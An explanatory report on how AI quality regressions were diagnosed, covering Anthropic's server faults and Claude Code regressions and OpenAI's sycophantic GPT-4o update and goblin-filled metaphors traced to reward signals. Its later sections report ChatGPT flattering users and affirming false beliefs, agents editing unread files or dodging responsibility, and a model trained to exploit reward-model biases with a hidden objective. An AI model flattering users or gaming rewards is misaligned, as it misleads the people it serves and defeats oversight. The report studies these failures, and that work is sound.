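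The faults also overlapped. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of hardware (TPUs, Nvidia's GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips), and each fault caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service but stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so two developers using the same model could give conflicting reports that were both accurate. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes an apology from Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, who mentions earlier capacity and reliability problems in July and August. Those earlier problems may have made the new complaints harder to pick out.

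Anthropic's privacy rules limit when its engineers can read conversations, particularly ones that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't examine the exchanges that had gone wrong.

InfoQ also reports a criticism from the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of single components. The published test for the compiler fault prints its results, and a person has to judge them. Hearn has a good point about top-k selection, because engineers can check the approximate operation against the exact one without judging the quality of Claude's writing. But a test of the approximate operation alone could have passed, because the fault depended so much on the surrounding code. To catch the fault, engineers would have had to run the check inside the full program and at many batch sizes.

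### How many trials a small fault requires

Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. A hypothetical example shows how small a drop in the average score a fault can cause. Suppose Claude normally completes 90% of test tasks, but only 60% of those whose requests a fault affects. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests would lower the average by 0.8% of 30 percentage points, or 0.24 points, to 89.76%.

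The tester runs n tasks before the change and n after it and compares the success rates, p₁ and p₂. Select Statistics gives this formula for the number of trials in each arm:

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The first factor depends on how sure the tester wants to be. It is (1.96 + 0.84)², or 7.84, for a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real drop. The sum in square brackets is the noise from each trial either succeeding or failing, here 0.09 + 0.0919. Multiplying the two and dividing by 0.0024² gives about 248,000 trials per arm.

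| Where the test requests go | Success rate with the fault | Drop | Trials per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic, 0.8% affected | 89.76% | 0.24 points | 248,000 |
| Ordinary traffic, 16% affected | 85.2% | 4.8 points | 740 |
| Affected servers only | 60% | 30 points | 29 |

A common shortcut uses the healthy group's noise for both groups and gives 245,000 and 610 for the first two rows. The number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the square of the drop, so a fault that affects twenty times as many requests causes a drop twenty times as large and takes roughly 400 times fewer trials to detect. A test aimed at the affected servers measures the full 30-point drop, because healthy requests don't dilute the average.

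The tester doesn't know in advance which servers are bad. Suppose there are 125 groups of servers and one is faulty. Testing each group at the 5% level would produce about six false alarms, so the tester divides the 5% by 125. This raises the number of trials needed to about 70 per group, or 8,800 altogether, plus a set of healthy runs for comparison, which is still a small fraction of 248,000.

The formula also assumes that trials are independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), by an Anthropic researcher, showed that treating related questions as independent made the margin of error on one benchmark about three times too small. Sticky routing creates the same problem, since a thousand requests from one session reveal little more about routing than one request does.

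Testers can remove some of the noise by giving both versions the same questions. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon (2026) count only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If neither version is worse, these should split about evenly. When they reran an unchanged model on 25,282 questions at temperature zero, 1.3% of the answers flipped between right and wrong, but nearly as many improved as worsened, and accuracy moved by only 0.02 points. On another model, they could attribute a drop of just 0.3 points to a real change. With so few chance flips, detecting the 0.24-point drop in the example would take roughly 20,000 questions. They also suggest leaving out questions that never flip, which made up almost half of one large benchmark.

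### What Anthropic changed, and what others can check

After the faults, Anthropic developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It promised to run quality evaluations continuously on production systems and to build tools for investigating users' complaints without weakening their privacy. It asked users to keep reporting bad answers through a command in Claude Code and the "thumbs down" button in its apps.

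Catching a routing error requires testing in production, but if test requests follow the same routes as other requests, only 0.8% of them will encounter a fault like this one, so the tests have to target every kind of server deliberately. These measures also cover only the servers, whereas the faults that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 came from changes to the product around the model.

Comparing individual tokens is much more sensitive than scoring finished tasks. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites Anthropic's case as a reason to compare tokens. A seed determines the random numbers used to draw tokens, so a trusted copy of the model with the same seed should choose almost the same ones. In the researchers' experiments, over 98% matched. Where a token differs, they measure how far it scored below the copy's own choice, and they average this over many tokens. The method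 could detect four-bit compression of a model's weights within 300 tokens. The researchers also simulated a fault that made 1% of draws ignore the model's probabilities and pick at random from the top 2 or top 32 tokens. They detected both versions on a small Llama model. On a Qwen model, harmless differences between kinds of GPU hid the top-2 version until the researchers gave more weight to rare, large deviations.

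Customers have no trusted copy of a closed model, but some can watch for changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the letter "x", request one token, and record the probabilities that the service reports for the most likely tokens. A statistical test then compares recent averages with earlier ones. They monitored 189 live services this way for over four months. At the prices they used, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, against $146 and $332 for two established methods. Only 23% of the services they could reach through one large gateway report these probabilities, though *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses services that return only text. These checks don't show whether a change made the model worse. Hourly checks would also have been slow to catch the misrouting of early August, because with a 0.8%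 chance of reaching a wrong server, they would have reached one about once every five days.

### Different answers at temperature zero

All these tests have to allow for the fact that a model that is working correctly can give different outputs for the same input, even at temperature zero. The explanation starts with rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of its additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,004 rounds to 1,000, and so does the next sum. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A model's probabilities come from enormous numbers of such additions, so their order can change the last digits of the result.

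*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces varying answers mainly to changes in batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. The small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up a sum differently when a server is handling 5 requests than when it is handling 200. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is, though not on what the other users wrote. Many engineers had blamed the GPU, whose thousands of parallel calculations might finish in a different order each time. The report shows that this explanation is mostly wrong. When the lab's researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

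The researchers asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When they switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

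A tiny rounding difference matters only when two tokens are almost equally probable. In an experiment in *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), answers produced on a busy server typically matched the reference for hundreds of tokens. After the first difference, most differed again almost immediately.

This variation makes individual answers less predictable without making the model worse on average. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. The wording of the response changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, but accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. Anthropic's engineers would have found it hard to tell this kind of harmless variation from the top-k fault, which also depended on batch size and made the same prompt succeed once and fail the next time.

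Setting the temperature to zero does not make an evaluation more trustworthy either. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because it changes the behaviour under test. A model with a 60% chance of answering a question correctly at its normal temperature may always answer it correctly at temperature zero, and the score would then not reflect the 40% chance of error at the normal temperature.

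### The price of repeatable answers

Kernels that always add in the same order can't adapt to the load, so they are slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after an improvement. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported that deterministic mode slowed SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, by 34% on average. SGLang also lets users fix the seed, so that answers repeat even above temperature zero. LMSYS recommended deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

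Gond and colleagues found that one request for a repeatable answer could slow every request in its batch. A server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second, but output fell to about 415 if one of the 11 required a repeatable answer, because the whole batch then had to use slower kernels. Their alternative generates text at full speed, then recomputes it in short stretches with a fixed order of addition. If the two versions differ, it goes back to the last matching token, but more than half the requests never need this. *MarginGate* (2026) reduces the work further by rechecking only where the top candidates for the next token are nearly tied. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a fixed size so that the fast kernels always add in the same way.

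By November 2026, the slowdown had become small in experiments. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the problem arises because the serving software switches kernels or settings as the load changes. Their system holds constant only the few values that determine that choice. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the repeatable modes built into SGLang and vLLM, another widely used serving program. vLLM's mode is still in beta, according to its documentation page *Batch Invariance*. New kernels could bring the problem back, particularly now that language models write some of them. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) proposes making batch invariance a condition for accepting such code.

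Repeatable answers would make some faults much easier to detect. If a server should return identical text at every batch size, a single differing answer is evidence of a fault. A tester could probably have caught the top-k error by sending the same prompt under varying loads. This method wouldn't show whether Claude behaves equally well on TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, because Xin and colleagues' guarantee holds only within one deployment, and different hardware may round numbers differently without being faulty.

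A repeatable server would also help the engineer investigating Anna Berg's refund. With the stored prompt, the same model version and the same seed, the model would pick Anders every time. The engineer could then change one thing, such as the order of the two customer records, and know that any difference in the model's choice came from that change. This works only if the harness supplies the search result it stored during the original run. If Anders has closed his account since then, a fresh search would return only Anna, and the rerun would succeed for a reason unrelated to the fault.

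## Product changes that made Claude Code worse in March and April 2026

From early March 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), a postmortem published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model: a setting, a programming error and a line in the prompt. The servers were running properly this time. The changes did not affect developers who sent prompts directly to the models through Anthropic's API.

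Anthropic began investigating in early March but could not at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems. The changes also reached different users on different dates. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the symptoms therefore varied widely with the date and the parts of the product each person used.

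### Less reasoning by default

A setting called effort controls how much reasoning Claude's models write before they answer. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, Claude Code's default effort was high. For some users, the model then reasoned for so long that the program looked frozen. Anthropic lowered the default to medium on 4 March, or on 3 March according to Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code.

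Anthropic made this trade-off deliberately, as its own tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Claude Code announced the change in a dialog and later showed the current setting more prominently, but most users stayed on medium. One of them commented under Cherny's explanation that they had noticed the change only when the output got much worse, and had lost about a day of work as a result. Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April, having misjudged how much users would mind the drop in quality.

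### The caching fault, turn by turn

Each prompt that Claude Code sends repeats the whole conversation, including the model's earlier reasoning, and the API normally reads most of this from a cache. According to Anthropic's documentation, the API matches each prompt against the cache from the beginning, so it must reprocess everything after any change. For most subscribers, the cache for the main conversation expires after an hour without use.

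Returning to a long session after lunch could therefore use up a lot of a subscriber's allowance. Cherny gave the extreme case of a conversation with 900,000 tokens, all of which the API would have to process at once. His team had tried advising users on social media and showing a tip in the product. It had also tested dropping old tool results, old messages or old reasoning from the prompt, and dropping the reasoning worked best. On 26 March Anthropic released a change that was meant to drop old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour, and then go back to sending the full reasoning. Because of a bug, the harness kept having the API clear old reasoning for the rest of the session.

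Anthropic's *Context editing* describes the instruction involved, which keeps reasoning only from the most recent turn. A turn consists of a user message and all the model and tool calls that follow it, so the API removes the earlier reasoning whenever the user writes again.

Suppose a developer is fixing a program that prints due dates. In turn 1, the model finds the error in a shared date function. It reasons that the payroll code depends on the function's current behavior, so it makes the fix in the invoice file instead. The developer goes to lunch and comes back 90 minutes later.

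| Turn | Developer's request | Earlier reasoning in the prompt, as designed | With the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct the dates on invoices | (none yet) | (none yet) |
| 2, after lunch | Do the same for credit notes | None, cleared once | None |
| 3 | Do the same for reminders | Turn 2 | None |
| 4 | Tidy up the duplicated code | Turns 2 and 3 | None |

In turn 2 the model has to work out the payroll problem again, a drawback Anthropic had accepted. In turn 3 it has to do so once more, perhaps by rereading the same files, and the developer sees an agent repeating itself. By turn 4 the prompt contains three edits that make the same correction, but not the reason for keeping them separate. The obvious way to tidy up is to move the correction into the shared function, which breaks payroll. The model's earlier warning about this is gone, though it could still discover the problem from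 the payroll code that remains in the prompt.

The problem got worse when a developer sent a message while a tool was running. A message such as "keep the old file names" started a new turn, and the API then discarded even the reasoning behind the work in progress. Users described the result as forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

Anthropic believes that the same fault led to the separate complaints about usage limits, because it caused cache misses. The change was meant to save tokens, but it probably increased token use. Suppose that in each turn, the model's first piece of reasoning is followed by 40,000 tokens of files and tool output. At the start of turn 3, a working harness would only add a short message to the cached prompt. With the fault, the API removes turn 2's reasoning, so the new prompt matches the cached one only up to that point, and the 40,000 tokens after it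 have to be processed again. The same happens to turn 3's tokens at the start of turn 4.

### Why reviews and tests missed it

The change passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests (which run the whole product), automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April, 15 days after releasing it, and spent more than a week of that time finding and confirming the cause.

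The fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which few tests would include. Even a test that simulated the idle hour could have missed it, because clearing the reasoning was correct for the first message after the break. To catch the fault, a test had to send a second message and check that the harness no longer requested the clearing.

Ordinary logs could also mislead an investigator, because the harness keeps the complete conversation while the API removes the reasoning just before the prompt reaches the model. An engineer reading the harness's copy would find reasoning that the model never received. To show what the model received, a trace has to include both the instruction sent with each request and the field in the API's reply that lists how many turns lost their reasoning and how many tokens that removed.

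Two unrelated experiments made the fault harder to reproduce. One concerned message queuing and ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning and happened to suppress the fault in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version. This removes one difference between staff and customers, but the display change would still have hidden the fault from most staff who used the command line.

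During the investigation, Anthropic reran its automated reviewer on the faulty code changes. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code repositories, and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it concerns one bug that the engineers already knew about. Anthropic doesn't report how many attempts it made or how many harmless changes Opus 4.7 would have flagged as faulty. Access to other repositories may matter as much as the model, since the bug involved the harness, the API and the handling of reasoning together. Anthropic is adding that access to its review tool.

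By July 2026, the Claude Code team was increasingly leaving the product's outer layers to automated review, though people still reviewed critical changes, according to notes by the programmer Simon Willison. In October, InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reported that Claude was writing roughly 90% of the product's code and that one proposed change had gone through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

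### Removing prompt lines one at a time

Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, tends to write at length. To shorten its output, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's standing instructions to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline in performance on the evaluations the team ran.

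After more complaints, the engineers ran ablations, which remove one component of a system to measure its effect. To test a line in a prompt, an engineer runs the same tasks with and without the line and compares the scores. Anthropic used a broader set of evaluations than before the release, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

Anthropic doesn't explain why the limit made Claude Code worse. One possible reason is that the text between tool calls stays in the prompt for later steps, so a model that writes less has less of its own text to refer to later. The postmortem attributes the harm to the line "in combination with other prompt changes". Deleting lines one at a time can miss such combinations, because it measures each line's effect only while all the others are present. If two lines each prevent the same mistake, deleting either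 has no effect, so both look useless. Testing every pair would reveal this, but a prompt of 40 lines has 780 pairs, and each needs its own run of the evaluations.

Testing even 40 single deletions on ten evaluations gives 400 comparisons, and some will show a drop by chance because evaluations are noisy. A drop on two models is less likely to be due to chance, though the models are related and were run on the same evaluation. Anthropic did not need to be certain, because removing one line was quick and easy.

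The line was a response to a habit of Opus 4.7, but users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 got it too. Anthropic now tells its developers to limit such instructions to the model they are meant for, and promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every prompt change. Willison's notes from July record that the company had recently cut the prompt by 80%, along with the advice that long lists of prohibitions can worsen the newest models' results.

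### An outside audit of one engineer's logs

Three weeks before the postmortem, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, filed a public issue on Claude Code's GitHub page titled "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates". The issue contained a detailed case that Claude Code had got worse. *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* dates it to 2 April. News reports usually credit Laurenzo with the analysis, but *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) attributes it to Ben Vanik, who worked on the same compiler project, IREE.

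*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (Vanik, 2026) covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from 30 January to 1 April. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the report from Vanik's logs. The agent read 6.6 files for every edit up to 12 February, but only 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files that the agent had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. Vanik's interruptions of the agent rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per 1,000 tool calls.

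A program can easily calculate these figures every day by counting reads and edits in logs that Claude Code already keeps, without anyone grading answers. A careful programmer reads code before changing it, so a steep fall in reads per edit is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that the edits were worse. For example, changing a name in 30 files takes many edits and few reads, even when the agent works perfectly.

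Reads fell by a third, from 46.5% to 31.0% of all tool calls, while edits more than doubled, from 7.1% to 15.4%. The extra edits therefore account for more of the change in the ratio than the missing reads do. The share of edits made to unread files is better evidence of carelessness, but its baseline is small. The report counts 72 such edits in the early period, or 6.2% of edits in that period. This implies a baseline of about 1,160 edits and 16,000 tool calls, which is only about 7% of the data.

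Vanik's work had also changed. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of IREE. In early March he began running five to ten or more at a time across ten projects, and agents started by other agents made 26% of that month's requests. The report acknowledges this expansion but has no comparison group to separate the effect of new work from that of a worse agent.

Some of the other figures are unreliable. The report states that API requests rose 80-fold, from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. But it also counts 5,608 messages from Vanik in February, and each message normally leads to at least one request, so the February figure is almost certainly incomplete. A script that Vanik wrote to stop the agent from giving up early fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. The report treats this as a jump from zero, although Vanik built the script in response to the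 behaviour and added each phrase it detects after a specific incident. The categories listed under the total of 173 add up to 149, and the daily counts to 176. A Hacker News reader pointed out that a 117% rise in corrections for dodging responsibility was from 6 cases to 13. If the two periods had contained equal amounts of work, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six.

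A provider could use such counts much better than one customer can, as Vanik suggested. Across thousands of users, one person's new project hardly moves the average. The provider can also release a new version to only some users at first and compare the two groups in the same week, when they are doing similar work. Cache misses would have been an even more direct signal of the March fault. Claude Code now reports them for each session, with a likely cause where it can identify one.

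On 6 April, when both the lower default and the caching fault were active, readers noted that an independent tracker of Claude Code's performance showed nothing unusual. A benchmark that starts every task in a fresh session would not trigger the caching fault, which occurs only after a session has been idle for an hour.

### Which of the audit's claims hold up

Cherny replied on GitHub that day. The report had argued that the decline coincided with the hiding of the model's reasoning, which began on 5 March and covered all sessions by 12 March. Cherny said that this changed only what users saw and that the model still reasoned as before, but that a model analysing the logs on a user's computer might conclude that the reasoning had gone because the logs no longer contained it. This objection doesn't affect the report's main finding, which is based on reads and edits, because those appear in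 the logs whether or not the reasoning does. It weakens the claim about reasoning after 12 March, which relies on estimating the length of the reasoning from the coded signature attached to each block. The two lengths were closely related in 7,146 blocks where Vanik had both the signature and the text, but nobody outside Anthropic can check whether they still were once the text was hidden.

The report's weekly figures can be set against the dates that Anthropic has given:

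| Week beginning | Reads per edit | Changes that week |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | (logs start on 30 January) |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking, 9 February |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Medium effort, 3 or 4 March; hiding of reasoning begins, 5 March |
| 9 March | 2.2 | |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Caching fault, 26 March |
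| 30 March | 1.6 | (logs end on 1 April) |

The postmortem confirms that Claude Code became worse in March, that it reasoned less by default and that some users' allowances drained too fast. The day after it appeared, Willison (2026) also concluded that the complaints had real causes in the harness. But Anthropic's three changes explain little of the fall in Vanik's own curve, most of which came before March. The caching fault overlaps with only the last week of his logs, and Anthropic added the prompt line two weeks after they end. If he was using maximum effort, as he wrote, the lower default would not have applied to him.

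His belief that Anthropic rations reasoning when its servers are busy is also unconfirmed. His estimates were lowest at 5 p.m. and 7 p.m. Pacific time, which he took as a sign of heavy load, but they were lower overall outside working hours than during them. In the postmortem, Anthropic doesn't mention load and says it never intentionally degrades its models.

Adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason, is a more plausible cause of the February fall. According to the report, the median block of reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters up to 8 February to 720 in late February, when the text was still visible. Cherny confirmed that adaptive thinking would have affected these figures, but said that it tends to work better than a fixed allowance. He later read five transcripts from another user, whose sessions had all run at high effort. The model had invented details,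 such as a version number and a list of software packages, in turns where it had not reasoned at all, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny wrote that adaptive thinking seemed to be allotting too little reasoning to some turns, and suggested switching it off. Some users found that this restored the earlier quality, but the user who had sent the transcripts kept getting similar errors. The postmortem, published about two weeks later, does not mention adaptive thinking.

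## Flattery and goblins in ChatGPT, traced to training

Anthropic could undo its three changes to Claude Code without retraining a model, but two faults in OpenAI's ChatGPT were harder to undo because training had built them into the models. In April 2025 an update made the chatbot flatter its users, and from late 2025 several models developed a habit of mentioning goblins. A complete trace of one flattering conversation would show a message and a reply but no malfunction. To find the cause, OpenAI had to examine what training had rewarded.

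### The rewards behind the April 2025 update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. A model first learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, and the training system scores the answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Because the score applies to a whole answer, training can also reinforce a turn of phrase that merely tends to appear in good answers.

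The April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, combined several changes, including ones involving user feedback, memory (ChatGPT's use of earlier conversations) and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear through unearned praise or agreement.

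A small calculation shows how two changes that are harmless separately can cause harm together. Suppose a user asks about a bad business idea, and the model can give a candid reply or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the candid reply 0.7 and the flattering one 0.6, while the approval signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight w, the total score is (1 − w) × primary + w × approval. The numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its weights.

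| Weight on approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, before the update | 0.680 | 0.630 |
| 16%, after either change alone | 0.668 | 0.648 |
| 22%, after both changes | 0.656 | 0.666 |

The flattering reply wins once the weight passes 20%. A team that tested each change separately would see the candid reply win both times, but training with both changes combined would favour flattery.

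### Good scores and uneasy testers

Before a release, OpenAI runs offline evaluations on fixed sets of tasks, runs safety evaluations, and has experienced staff talk to the model. It then gives the new version to a small share of users in an A/B test and compares their reactions with everyone else's.

In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that OpenAI made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and tested a handful on users. Users preferred the answers from a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language.

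OpenAI confirms that some expert testers had doubts about the update. But it had not asked them to check for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. None of the release evaluations measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. The company therefore weighed the testers' vague unease against good evaluation results and a successful A/B test, and released the update.

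The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed ChatGPT's standing instructions late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

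Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared OpenAI's account to a good outage postmortem and thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over the testers. He was right about this release, but letting any tester's unease block a launch would also stop many good updates. OpenAI's new process gives testers' impressions a formal role, and problems of personality, reliability, hallucination or deception can now block a launch even when the A/B test looks good. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates with their known limitations.

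### Which causes OpenAI established

OpenAI established that the released model was sycophantic, that training had included the new feedback signal, and that the release checks had not measured sycophancy. It was less certain how training had produced the flattery, and called its explanation an "early assessment" in which each change "may have played a part" and user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen cases in which the model's stored memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

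It is also unclear how new the feedback signal was. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier that week, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a regular part of training the company's models. It attributes the update's flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later reported more firmly that OpenAI's teams had traced the problem to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users liked.

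An ablation would be better evidence. OpenAI could retrain the model once without the feedback signal and once without the memory changes, then compare how much each version flatters users. It reported no such experiment. Each comparison would need its own training run, whereas Anthropic's engineers could test a line in Claude Code's prompt by deleting it.

### How approval can rise as answers get worse

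Anthropic's evaluations missed the server faults of 2025 partly because the drop in quality was small compared with the noise. A larger A/B test would not have helped OpenAI in the same way, because users really did prefer the new version and more data would only have made OpenAI more confident in releasing it.

Experiments support this explanation. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than answers that did not flatter them. This was true both when they considered hypothetical situations and when they talked to a live model. They also trusted the sycophantic model's competence and integrity more.

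*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises the version of this research later published in *Science*, which had 2,405 participants. People who received validating advice about a conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or make peace. A thumbs-up at the end of such a conversation records that the user liked being told they were right, but not the quarrel that continues afterwards. Similarly, Anna Berg might have given a thumbs-up to the polite message about a refund that never reached her.

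OpenAI used user approval both as a reward in training and as a measure in the A/B test. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on the test, so the test was a poor check on the reward. Choosing the most popular of several candidates also favored such a model.

Another experiment that Wu and colleagues describe makes the good offline evaluations less surprising. Researchers trained five models to sound warmer, which did not lower the models' scores on standard benchmarks. But on consequential tasks, the warmer models made errors 10 to 30 percentage points more often than the originals. They also more readily affirmed false beliefs, particularly when the user expressed sadness.

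Removing flattery from a model also lowers any metric that the flattery had raised. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional ideas. Outside experts judged it safer, but some users found it cold. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October that the safer version was not connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. By then the reporters had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. This count doesn't establish how many of the crises sycophancy caused, but a company tracking daily use could have counted some of these people as satisfied customers.

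### From word counts to one personality

After the April update, OpenAI promised to let users choose from several default personalities. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how training for one of these personalities led its models to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

The investigation began in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked colleagues to include those words in the search. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. Neither increase seemed alarming at the time, and the counts did not show the cause.

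The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. This time OpenAI broke down the mentions of "goblin" by the personality that users had selected. One option, "Nerdy", told the model to be a playful, nerdy mentor and to undercut pretension through playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions.

The rate of mentions under Nerdy is about 78 times the rate elsewhere. For example, if 100,000 responses contained 300 mentions, the 2,500 Nerdy responses would contain 200 of them, or 8 per 100 responses. The other 97,500 responses would contain 100, or about 0.103 per 100. Nerdy's rate is only about 27 times the average for all responses, because the Nerdy responses raise that average.

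Chance could not plausibly produce such a difference, and a general fashion for goblins would have spread more evenly across personality settings. But users choose their own setting, and people who select Nerdy may also talk more about fantasy games, where goblins are a normal topic. The split gave OpenAI a place to look but did not establish that training was the cause. It also did not explain the third of mentions that came from conversations without the Nerdy instructions.

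Counting works well when a fault shows up as a specific word. Software can find every "goblin" in a million responses, but a person or a judge model has to decide whether praise was deserved. Wu and colleagues note that phrase counts measure surface language, while a test for sycophancy has to compare what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted. Some faults are even harder to detect from a model's answers. When Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit the biases of reward systems, simple tests of its answers did not uncover its hidden objective, although inspecting its internal computation gave a clue.

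### Comparing the reward scores

OpenAI suspected that its training for personalities was amplifying the habit, since goblins had become more common from one model to the next. For each task in reinforcement learning, its staff used the coding agent Codex to compare the scores of models' answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of answers that did not. This removes much of the problem with the split by personality, because answers to a task about fantasy games are compared only with other answers to the same task.

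The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets or the size of the difference in scores. If there were 21 datasets, for example, 76.2% would be 16 of them, and 21 coin tosses would produce at least 16 heads about once in 75 attempts.

The comparison still does not prove that the signal rewarded mentions of goblins. Answers that mention them may also be more playful in other ways, and the signal may have rewarded the playfulness. An engineer could check by changing only "a little goblin in your code" to "a little fault in your code" and scoring the answer again. OpenAI reports no such test. Training would make goblins more common in either case, because it reinforces the whole answer. But if the signal rewarded playfulness, removing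 the goblins might not be enough, because the same reward could produce a different verbal tic.

### Why the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the prompt contained the Nerdy instructions. To find out why goblins also appeared without those instructions, it tracked goblin mentions both with and without them during training. As mentions rose with the instructions, they rose by nearly the same relative proportion without them. For example, if the two rates start at 78 and 1 per 10,000 responses and both increase tenfold, they end at 780 and 10. Goblins have then become more common in both groups, even though most mentions still occur under Nerdy.

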